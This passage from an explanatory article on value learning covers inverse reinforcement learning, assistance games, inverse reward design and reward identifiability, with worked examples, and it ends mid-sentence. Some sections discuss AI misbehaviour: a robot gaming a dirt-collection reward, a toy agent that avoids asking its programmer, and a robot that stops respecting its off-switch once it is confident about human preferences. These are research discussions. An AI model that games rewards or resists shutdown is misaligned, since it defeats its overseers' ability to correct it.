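# Reward uncertainty in value learning: treating a person's objective as an unknown to be inferred

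## What does it mean to treat a person's objective as unknown?

Reward uncertainty is an approach to designing AI systems in which a machine works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. In most AI systems, engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Under reward uncertainty, the machine pursues the person's own objective, starts out unsure what it is, and treats whatever the person does or says as evidence about it. Researchers often call this learning process *value learning*. The technical work grew out of research in the late 1990s on inferring goals from behaviour, and later writers adopted it as a way to keep very capable machines under human control.

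### The standard design and how it goes wrong

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual arrangement, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Control engineers who minimise a cost function and economists who maximise utility work in much the same way.

The common mathematical setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which models a task as states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers meaning better. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. The vacuum-cleaner world in Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* is about as small as such a model gets. There are two squares,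 each clean or dirty, and the robot stands on one of them, which makes eight states. It can go left, go right or suck. One simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. If the reward is one point per clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, no policy does better. Take away a point for every move, though, and the same policy does badly, because the robot goes on shuttling between two clean squares. (The robot senses only the square beneath it, so part of the state is hidden. The name for an MDP with hidden parts is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and it will come up again.)

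Suppose the designer rewards the robot for the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. If the robot can also empty its bag, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again, repeatedly. With 50 grams of dirt in the room, cleaning it once earns 50 points, while twenty rounds of cleaning and dumping earn 1,000. Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding a clean floor instead, perhaps with a penalty for noise and electricity. They generally advise designers to reward the result they want, not the behaviour they imagine will produce it. This is good advice, but it can still leave the objective incomplete. A robot that does a mediocre job all the time and one that cleans furiously between long breaks can reach the same average cleanliness, and a household may well care which one it gets.

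Engineers accept this because writing out the behaviour itself is even harder. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that a policy for steering a robot through a cluttered room is hard to write by hand, so designers state a goal and leave a general-purpose optimiser to find the actions. This approach can fail in an unusual way. A recommendation system that fills people's screens with extreme or addictive material because such material holds their attention is doing well by the measure its designers chose, so a better optimiser would make matters worse. By contrast, when a self-driving system crashes because its vision software misread the road, better vision fixes the problem. The recommendation system can't detect the gap between its stated goal and the designers' real one, because the real goal appears nowhere in the system.

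### Putting an unknown into the objective

To treat the objective as unknown, we can write the reward as R(s, a; θ), where s is the state, a is the action and θ is the *latent reward parameter*, the unobserved quantity that determines which reward function the person has. θ might be a single number, such as how much someone minds noise compared with dust, or a long list of weights. In the basic version, the person knows θ but the machine doesn't.

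The machine starts with a *prior*, its probabilities over the possible values of θ before any evidence. It then watches the person. For each θ it asks how probable the observed behaviour would be if that θ were the true one. This probability is the *likelihood*, and it comes from a *human model*, an assumed link from a person's reward function to their behaviour. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the machine's probabilities once it has taken the evidence into account:

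P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

The machine then picks the action with the highest expected reward for the person, weighting each possible reward function by its probability:

choose a to maximise Σ P(θ | behaviour) × R(s, a; θ), summing over θ

In a task with many steps it does the same for whole policies and the sum of rewards they bring.

Suppose a kitchen robot doesn't know whether its owner wants coffee or tea this morning, and its prior probability for each is 0.5 (the numbers in this example are invented). Making the right drink is worth 10, and making the wrong one is worth −10. Boiling the kettle and leaving the rest to the owner is worth 4 either way. An owner who wants coffee reaches for the coffee tin 90% of the time and the tea caddy 10% of the time, and these probabilities are reversed for an owner who wants tea. If the owner reaches for the coffee tin, the posterior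 probability that they want coffee is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

| Robot's action | Reward if the owner wants coffee | Reward if the owner wants tea | Expected reward before any evidence | Expected reward after the owner reaches for the coffee tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 10 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| Make tea | −10 | 10 | 0 | −8 |
| Boil the kettle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

So the robot boils the kettle while it is in the dark and makes coffee once it has seen the tin.

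If the robot had to act at once and could never learn anything more, the designer could simply average the possible reward functions and give it the result. The robot would maximise a fixed reward of 0, 0 and 4 for the three actions and behave exactly as before. Russell accepts this, but answers that the averaging is invalid when more evidence about the true objective may arrive. In the kitchen, a robot that acts at once can expect a reward of 4. One that waits to see which container the owner reaches for can expect 8, since either sighting leaves it 90% sure of the owner's objective. The averaged reward does not reflect this gain, because under it the kettle scores 4 whichever container the owner takes. Russell sees the main difference between the old design and the new one as this flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are running.

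According to Russell, AI researchers in the 1980s stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world for certain, but most kept assuming that it knows the objective. They did so even for problems like recommending medical treatment, where the wishes of the patient, the relatives and the hospital vary from case to case and are not recorded in advance.

### The robot should not want coffee

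A machine that treats a person's objective as unknown should learn what the person wants without coming to want it for itself. Newcomers often miss this distinction and think the machine should infer a person's reward function from their behaviour and then act on it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of coffee. People's behaviour in the morning gives a robot plenty of evidence that they want coffee, but a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee too, and would soon compete with its owner for it.

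Their solution is to give the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, and have it learn what that objective requires. On Monday it doesn't know whether serving this person means coffee or tea, and by Friday it has a good idea, but it is trying to do the same thing on both days. Economists study how an employer can get good work out of an employee with desires of their own (the *principal–agent problem*), whereas this robot has no interests except the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute any remaining misalignment entirely to what the person knows and the robot doesn't.

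A toy case in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) shows why the distinction matters. An agent is split 50–50 over whether the right thing is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask its programmer first. Suppose it judges everything, including what it will do after the answer, by the mixed values it holds now. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up making the cake or causing the deaths, for an average of 1. If it causes the deaths without asking, it gets 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

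An agent with a fixed goal of doing whatever is in fact right calculates differently. If the answer is "cake", a cake counts for its full value of 1, and if the answer is "death", three deaths count for 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for acting without asking, so the agent asks. The answer is useful information to this agent, whereas in the first version it was a threat to the values the agent already had. Armstrong goes on to show that subtler versions of the problem remain even with a fixed goal, so fixing the goal removes one reason for avoiding questions but perhaps not all of them.

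### From Wiener to *Human Compatible*

Norbert Wiener raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), long before the proposal to treat the objective as unknown. He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He traced the danger to incomplete communication between people and machine about the purpose, which is close to the modern diagnosis. His warning still required people to get the purpose right before starting the machine.

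The technical work begins with Russell's three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. Ng and Russell hoped to help machines learn skills from experts and to find out what natural systems optimise. They inferred the reward instead of simply copying the policy because they saw the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the early methods chose one by a rule of thumb, which discarded the uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) kept it by combining prior knowledge with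 an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, first published in 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled a helper's task as a POMDP whose hidden state is the other person's goal. They had in mind software for office workers and for people with dementia. In the longer 2014 version, Fern and colleagues call this model a hidden-goal MDP and prove that the best assistive action is very hard to compute in general, even when actions have perfectly predictable effects.

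In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) considered what would happen if machines improved themselves far beyond human ability. A reinforcement learner of that kind would maximise its expected rewards, which aren't human goals. Dewey instead proposed "value learners", agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function. The proposal depends heavily on someone giving these agents an account of what counts as evidence about that function.

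The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues joined these lines. Fern's group had treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player in a game, who has the same reward as the robot and a reason to teach it. They named this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though it is now usually called an *assistance game*. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the approach to a general audience as three principles, which Russell restates in the later chapter. The machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences", it is initially unsure what those preferences are, and the evidence about them ultimately comes from human behavior.

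Researchers are still refining the model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, stresses that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. It also notes that a robot that sees actions it finds very improbable under every hypothesis would typically lose confidence in its model and do nothing.

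### Three claims that people run together

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that AI systems will stay safe because they are unsure what people want and have to turn to people to find out. This view combines three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

A machine that treats a person's reward as unknown can try to learn it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe a robot that learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto by hearing which of two amounts they prefer. After thirty comparisons, the robot has a curve that yields the same preferences as the true one. More comparisons wouldn't recover the true curve, because they reveal the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. What a robot learns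 also depends on its model of how the person behaves. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner keeps biscuits in the coffee tin, and so reaches for it on half of tea mornings. If the robot doesn't know this, then when it sees the owner reach for the tin, it puts the probability that the owner wants coffee at 0.9 instead of about 0.64. It makes coffee because it calculates an expected value of 8, but the correct value is about 2.9, which is less than that of boiling the kettle.

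A separate claim is that uncertainty makes the machine behave better while it is still learning. Whether it does depends on how bad a mistake could be under the reward functions its designers let it consider. In the kettle example, if the wrong drink were worth 0 instead of −10, making coffee on a 50–50 guess would be worth 5, which beats the kettle, even though the robot would be just as unsure as before. Russell accordingly makes the formal result that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to people conditional on assumptions about the bias of the prior and about its *support*, the set of reward functions to which the prior gives some probability. If the true reward function starts with a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the person does.

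Another claim is that uncertainty makes a machine correctable, so that it lets people overrule it or switch it off. Russell argues that an uncertain robot has a non-negative incentive to allow a shutdown, but that incentive could be zero. Benavoli and colleagues write more bluntly that building a robot to the three principles does not guarantee control over it, since control ultimately depends on being able to switch the robot off. In their model, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. That condition may not be sufficient, and it poses a problem for the approach because the robot becomes less uncertain as it learns what the person wants.

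## How can a machine infer a reward from what a person does?

In the kitchen example, the robot was given a 90% probability that an owner who wants coffee reaches for the coffee tin. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood like this, P(behaviour | θ), for every θ. A reward function alone does not supply one because it only ranks outcomes, and someone who loves coffee may still make tea because they are half asleep or the coffee has run out. The designer therefore has to assume a human model that links rewards to actions. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most IRL algorithms use one of three: exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy.

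### Three human models

Exact optimality means that the person always takes the best action for their reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from this assumption. Suppose a machine considers two hypotheses about its owner, one in which coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, and another in which tea is worth 1 and coffee 0. If the owner makes coffee once, the probability of the tea hypothesis falls to zero. If they make tea the next day, the probability of the coffee hypothesis also falls to zero, leaving the machine with no hypothesis. Because people make mistakes, most later work uses a model that allows for them.

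*Boltzmann rationality* makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), summing over the available actions a′

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s and act optimally from then on. The formula uses Q because many actions, such as reaching for a tin, bring no reward themselves but lead to reward later. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach exactly optimal ones.

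With β = 1, an owner who prefers coffee makes it with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73, and an owner who prefers tea makes coffee with probability 0.27. If the two hypotheses each have a prior of one half, the posterior for the coffee hypothesis after one cup of coffee is (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73. Each further cup multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so three cups bring them to about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. With β = 5, each cup multiplies the odds by about 148, and three cups bring them to more than three million to one.

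| What the owner makes | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Exact optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee once | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Coffee three times | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9999997 | 1 |
| Coffee twice, tea once | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.993 | No hypothesis survives |

The odds in this example depend only on β times the difference between the number of coffees and the number of teas. A cup of tea therefore cancels the evidence from a cup of coffee rather than ruling anything out. One choice at β = 3 shifts the posterior as much as three choices of the same drink at β = 1.

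The β a machine assumes therefore determines how quickly its confidence grows, and designers often fix it in advance. Suppose the owner's real β is 1, so they make the drink they like less on 27% of mornings. A machine that assumes β = 5 and observes one of those mornings first will assign 99% probability to the wrong preference.

Penalties for an action also affect the evidence, through Q. Suppose the coffee has run out and a trip to the shop reduces the reward by 0.7. For an owner who prefers coffee, Q is now 0.3 for coffee and 0 for tea, and for an owner who prefers tea it is −0.7 and 1. With β = 1, if the owner goes out for coffee, the posterior for the coffee hypothesis rises to 0.79, compared with 0.73 on an ordinary morning. If the owner has tea, it falls to 0.33, compared with 0.27.

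Psychologists and economists use the Boltzmann formula widely, and one argument for it assumes rather little about people. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) consider a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some distance of the best one. The Boltzmann formula describes the most random way such a person could choose, so it adds no further assumptions. The greater the distance, the smaller the β. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also cites several experiments in which the formula predicted human actions well. Still, Skalse and Abate point to visible differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models, and they expect any simple model to be wrong to some degree.

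*Maximum causal entropy* also describes a noisy person, but one who accounts for the noise when planning. This person maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random their choices are. For a single choice between coffee and tea, the model gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann rationality. The two models differ when a task has several steps. A Boltzmann-rational person may make a mistake now, yet values each action as if they would make none later. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect traveller takes the faster route, but one who might miss a connection may well prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures the second traveller's reasoning.

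*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives another example, in which three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two of them share an opening stretch and then split, and the third is separate from the start. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes each of the two turnings at A half the time, and so takes the separate route 50% of the time and each of the other two 25% of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The choice of model therefore affects what the machine infers. If real drivers use the routes equally, two thirds of them take the shared stretch. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will then conclude that the two routes along it are better than the separate one by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), even though all three are equally good.

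*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means the person's choices depend only on what has happened so far. The 2008 version lacked this condition. The omission makes no difference when actions have predictable effects, but it can mislead when chance plays a part. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the problem with a longer, safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to that goal or to a disaster worth −100. The older model in effect lets the person choose the lucky outcome for a fixed penalty of 0.69. It can therefore predict that an impatient person will take the shortcut, even though the safe path has the higher expected reward.

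### Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Boltzmann model to whole tasks. The machine knows how the task works and has a record of the states an expert was in and the actions they took. It computes a posterior over reward functions R:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R), multiplying over the recorded steps

Multiplying the steps' probabilities like this requires the expert to follow one fixed policy throughout and not to be experimenting. The result is a distribution over reward functions because a record of behaviour rarely singles out one. In a small example from the paper, the expert keeps returning to a state from which it randomly either stays put or moves to one of two other states. A high reward at any of the three would explain this behaviour. Some of this ambiguity remains however much behaviour the machine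 observes.

The designer puts background knowledge into the prior. If most situations probably don't matter, the designer can choose a prior that puts most rewards near zero. For a task with a definite goal, it makes more sense to use a prior under which most rewards are low and a few are high.

The posterior is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability. If a change would lower the probability to, say, a third of its current value, the algorithm accepts it one time in three. In the long run, PolicyWalk visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability, so the visited functions approximate the posterior. Each step can be slow because a new reward function may have a new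 optimal policy, and the likelihood depends on that policy's Q-values. PolicyWalk saves time by adjusting the previous policy instead of solving the task from scratch.

On simulated tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states, this method recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies it learned lost less reward. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that if the expert is perfectly optimal and the machine knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior.

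Maximum-entropy IRL instead looks for a single reward function, the one that makes the observed routes most probable. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and that the probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward). The algorithm adjusts the weights until the average of each feature predicted by the model matches the observed average. For example, if real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles.

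They tested it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices had recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. Given the start and end of a trip not used in fitting, the model predicted a route that overlapped with the driver's real one for 78.8% of the distance on average. The overlap was 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77.3% for one that used action-by-action Boltzmann choices, as Bayesian IRL does. In this test, learning the drivers' preferences improved predictions more than changing the form of the noise did.

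The "entropy" in the name refers to randomness in the drivers' behaviour, not to the machine's uncertainty about their preferences. The algorithm returns one set of weights, with no indication of how different they could have been, but it scales better than Bayesian IRL. Gleave and Toyer report that methods from this family had learned rewards from raw pixels and controlled simulated robots with many joints, while Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments such as small grids.

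Researchers have kept trying to close that gap. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) extends the Bayesian approach to control from images by using people's preferences between demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the Boltzmann model with an approximate posterior, then uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the most informative starting point for the expert's next demonstration. A single best-fit reward could not guide that choice, because it doesn't show what the machine is still uncertain about.

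### Comparisons, corrections and clean carpets

People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrating a task. Jeon and colleagues noticed that a machine can treat most of them as choices. To do so, the designer specifies what the person could have done instead (the *choice set*) and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour (the *grounding*). The Boltzmann formula then supplies the likelihood:

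P(c | θ) = exp(β r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(c′; θ)), summing over the choice set

where r(c; θ) is the average reward of the robot behaviours that option c stands for. They call this scheme *reward-rational choice*.

It applies most directly to pairwise comparisons. Someone watches a robot do a task in two ways, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and says which they prefer. The choice set contains just those two, and each stands for itself:

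P(person prefers ξ₁ | θ) = exp(β r(ξ₁; θ)) / (exp(β r(ξ₁; θ)) + exp(β r(ξ₂; θ)))

If the first option's reward is higher by 1 and β = 1, the probability that the person chooses it is 0.73, as it was for coffee, because only the difference between the two rewards matters.

The choice set is less obvious for a physical correction. When a person pushes a robot's arm during a movement, the alternatives are pushes in any other direction. The grounding smoothly bends the robot's planned path so that it passes through the point to which the person pushed the arm. The robot then learns that the bent path is probably better than the paths other pushes would have produced, and it may also learn something about later movements.

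An instruction stands for all the behaviours that satisfy it. Standing still satisfies "Do not go into the water", so a robot that took the instruction literally might do nothing. But an owner who wanted the robot to stand still could have said so more simply. The formula compares the chosen words with the alternatives, so the robot can infer that the owner wants it to go somewhere by a dry route.

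Even a room that someone has left can be evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet, and the carpet is pristine. If people didn't mind walking on the carpet and crossed it on half of their trips, it would be untouched after ten trips only about once in a thousand times. The robot therefore has good reason to avoid the carpet, even though it never saw anyone walk around it.

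The machine combines several signals by multiplying their likelihoods, which assumes that the signals are independent once θ is known. Each kind of signal can have its own β. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the kind of feedback a person picks is itself evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, and probably had a reason not to.

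The scheme depends on correctly identifying the choice set, meaning the options the person was choosing between. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

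### From a posterior to a single reward model

Pairwise comparisons are the basis of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score each answer. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded judgements as probable as possible under the comparison formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

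Researchers usually keep one best estimate of the reward and discard the rest of the posterior. Jeon and colleagues explain that the full Bayesian calculation is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or compute only the maximum-likelihood reward. Their examples of the latter include Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences with deep neural networks.

A system given only the best estimate of a reward difference has to treat weak and strong evidence for it alike. Suppose people compare two answers four times and prefer the first three times. With β = 1, the best estimate is that the first answer is better by log 3, or about 1.1. If they compare the answers 400 times and prefer the first 300 times, the best estimate is the same. But if the machine starts with a flat prior over the difference, there is still a one-in-eight chance after four comparisons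 that the second answer is better. After 400 comparisons, that chance is negligible.

### A written reward as evidence

A machine can also learn from the reward function its designer writes down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating that function as an observation about the true reward, valid for the settings the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. A robot that optimises this function literally will drive through lava if that is the shorter route.

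Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by the true standard, in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

This is the Boltzmann model again, with a designer choosing among reward functions instead of an owner choosing among drinks. A larger β means a more skilful designer. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then runs IRL as though it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

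Suppose the true reward for entering a lava square could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal prior probabilities (these numbers are invented). There is no lava in training, so all three values lead to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about the true value from Alice's choice of 0, and its posterior for lava is the same as its prior. It learns a lot about grass and dirt from her reward function, because different values for those would have changed what it did in training.

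Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square adds 2 to the reward by shortening the trip. The average of the three values is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward expects to gain 2 and takes the shortcut, as a literal-minded robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward function among samples from its posterior. In the worst case, the shortcut gives a net reward of -8, so the robot goes around.

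"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. The main measure was how often the robot entered a lava square. In the simpler experiments, the robot could identify each type of terrain, including lava, but the written reward did not cover lava. In a variation, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor gave the same reading for lava as for the target, and the other gave the same reading for lava as for grass. A robot that followed the written reward could head for the lava as if it were the target. The inverse-reward-design robot allowed for the possibility that its designer might have meant either sensor, and went to the target on which both agreed. It reliably avoided the lava in these experiments.

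In a harder set of experiments, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer had fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. When the reward used those numbers directly, the results were about as good as before. Every method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target and then based the reward on the labels. The classifier could easily label at least one lava square as a target.

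The experiments used a simulated designer, so they show that the method works when its assumption about designers is roughly true, but not that the assumption is true of people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name other limits. A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method requires solving a planning problem many times, and it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features, so it can fail if the true reward is very different. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this last restriction, requiring only that the machine can approximate a posterior over the possible true rewards.

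Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis extends the approach to designers who revise their reward function. The robot learns from the whole sequence of attempts, including the ones the designer later replaced. In studies with human participants, this reduced the effort of designing a reward and improved the robot's performance in environments the participants had not designed for.

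## How much does rational behaviour reveal about the reward behind it?

The methods in the last section used limited data and human models that are at best roughly right. Suppose instead that a machine has an exactly correct human model and has watched someone long enough to know their whole policy. *Identifiability* is about whether this would single out the person's reward function and, if not, which others would remain possible. More data of the same kind can't rule those out. If two reward functions give the same probability to everything the person does, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior, as happened with lava in "Inverse Reward Design".

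### Constants, units and hidden preferences

In 2000, Ng and Russell pointed out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, because someone who gets 0 whatever they do can't do any better. So if we model the person as exactly optimal, no observation can rule out that they don't care about anything. Ng and Russell avoided this answer with a rule of thumb that prefers reward functions under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. A noisy human model deals with the problem more directly, because a Boltzmann-rational person with a constant reward would choose at random. An owner who makes coffee on 73% of mornings must therefore care about something.

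Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtract 1 from each and divide by 3, and the rewards become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An optimal agent behaves identically under both sets in every possible environment, much as a room is equally warm in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. (If people are noisy and the machine knows β, it can recover the scale too, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Only the added constant is then left.)

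Other ambiguity matters when the environment changes. In another of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a grid world takes the shortest route to a square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y, though less, and pass through y whenever one of the shortest routes allows. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this grid. If the walls are then moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent heads for y, it values y, and the distances give some idea of how much. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental* because new experiments can remove it.

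### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward function that leaves the best behaviour alone. It is called *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and whenever the person goes from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to their reward. Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the person multiplies the value of a reward for each step they have to wait.

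Suppose γ = 0.5, and let Φ be 6 in the garden and 0 in the house. Shaping then adds 3 to the reward for going out into the garden, subtracts 3 for each further step spent there, and subtracts 6 for coming back in. Someone who goes out and comes straight back gets an extra 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. Someone who stays out for one more step gets an extra 3 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 6 = 0. In general, the additions along any path cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the person can't change. They therefore have no reason to act differently, even though a machine using the shaped reward as a record of their preferences would treat them as enjoying going into the garden and hating leaving it.

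### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy when the person follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. Let π be a policy that gives every action some probability. Then for any function v over states, the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s), summing over the next states s′

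yields the policy π. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to s′, and λ is the weight on the entropy bonus, which plays the part of 1/β. The function v turns out to be the person's value function, the total they can expect from each state onwards, including the bonus. Each v gives one reward function, and no reward function outside this family yields π. The two terms containing v are potential shaping, with Φ = −v.

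Counting shows why a policy leaves so much of the reward undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. In a task with 100 states and five actions, even a perfectly known policy supplies only 400 independent numbers for 500 unknowns.

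Take a person with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move", where moving takes them to the other state. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose they pick each action half the time. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, so the formula gives these rewards for two choices of v:

| v | Stay in state 1 | Move from state 1 | Stay in state 2 | Move from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
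| (4, 0) | 1.31 | 3.31 | −0.69 | −2.69 |

In the first row the person is indifferent to everything. In the second they have strong preferences that cancel out. Moving from state 1 brings 2 more immediately than staying, but staying keeps them in a state worth 4, which is worth 2 after discounting by half. From state 2, moving brings 2 less immediately than staying but leads to the state worth 4, so the two options balance again. The person therefore behaves the same way in both rows. Their choices depend on the sum of what they get now and what they expect later, so watching them in one setting doesn't separate the two.

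More recent work has extended the theorem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it for tasks with a fixed number of steps and uses assumptions about the reward's sparsity and rank to help identify the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much more general state and action spaces, where potential shaping is again the only ambiguity, apart from rewards in situations the person never reaches.

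### What a second environment adds

Now suppose "move" fails in state 1, so that both actions leave the person where they are. What happens later is then the same for both, and only the immediate reward affects the choice. If the first row of the table is correct, the person still picks each action half the time. If the second row is correct, "move" is better by 2, and they pick it with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%.

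If a machine settles on the first row when the second is true, it rates all actions equally and may well choose "stay" every time. That loses 2 at every step, or 4 in total after discounting. The opposite mistake loses no reward in this setting, because all actions are equally good under the first row.

Observing the person in both settings determines the reward function up to an added constant. According to the formula, "move" is better than "stay" in state 1 by half the difference between v(1) and v(2). If the person chooses "move" 88% of the time once it has stopped working, it must be better by 2, so v(1) exceeds v(2) by 4.

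Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the same reward function produces behaviour in two settings that differ enough, either in the discount factor or in the effects of actions. Write γ̃ and T̃ for the discount factor and transition chances in the second setting. The exact condition is that the equation

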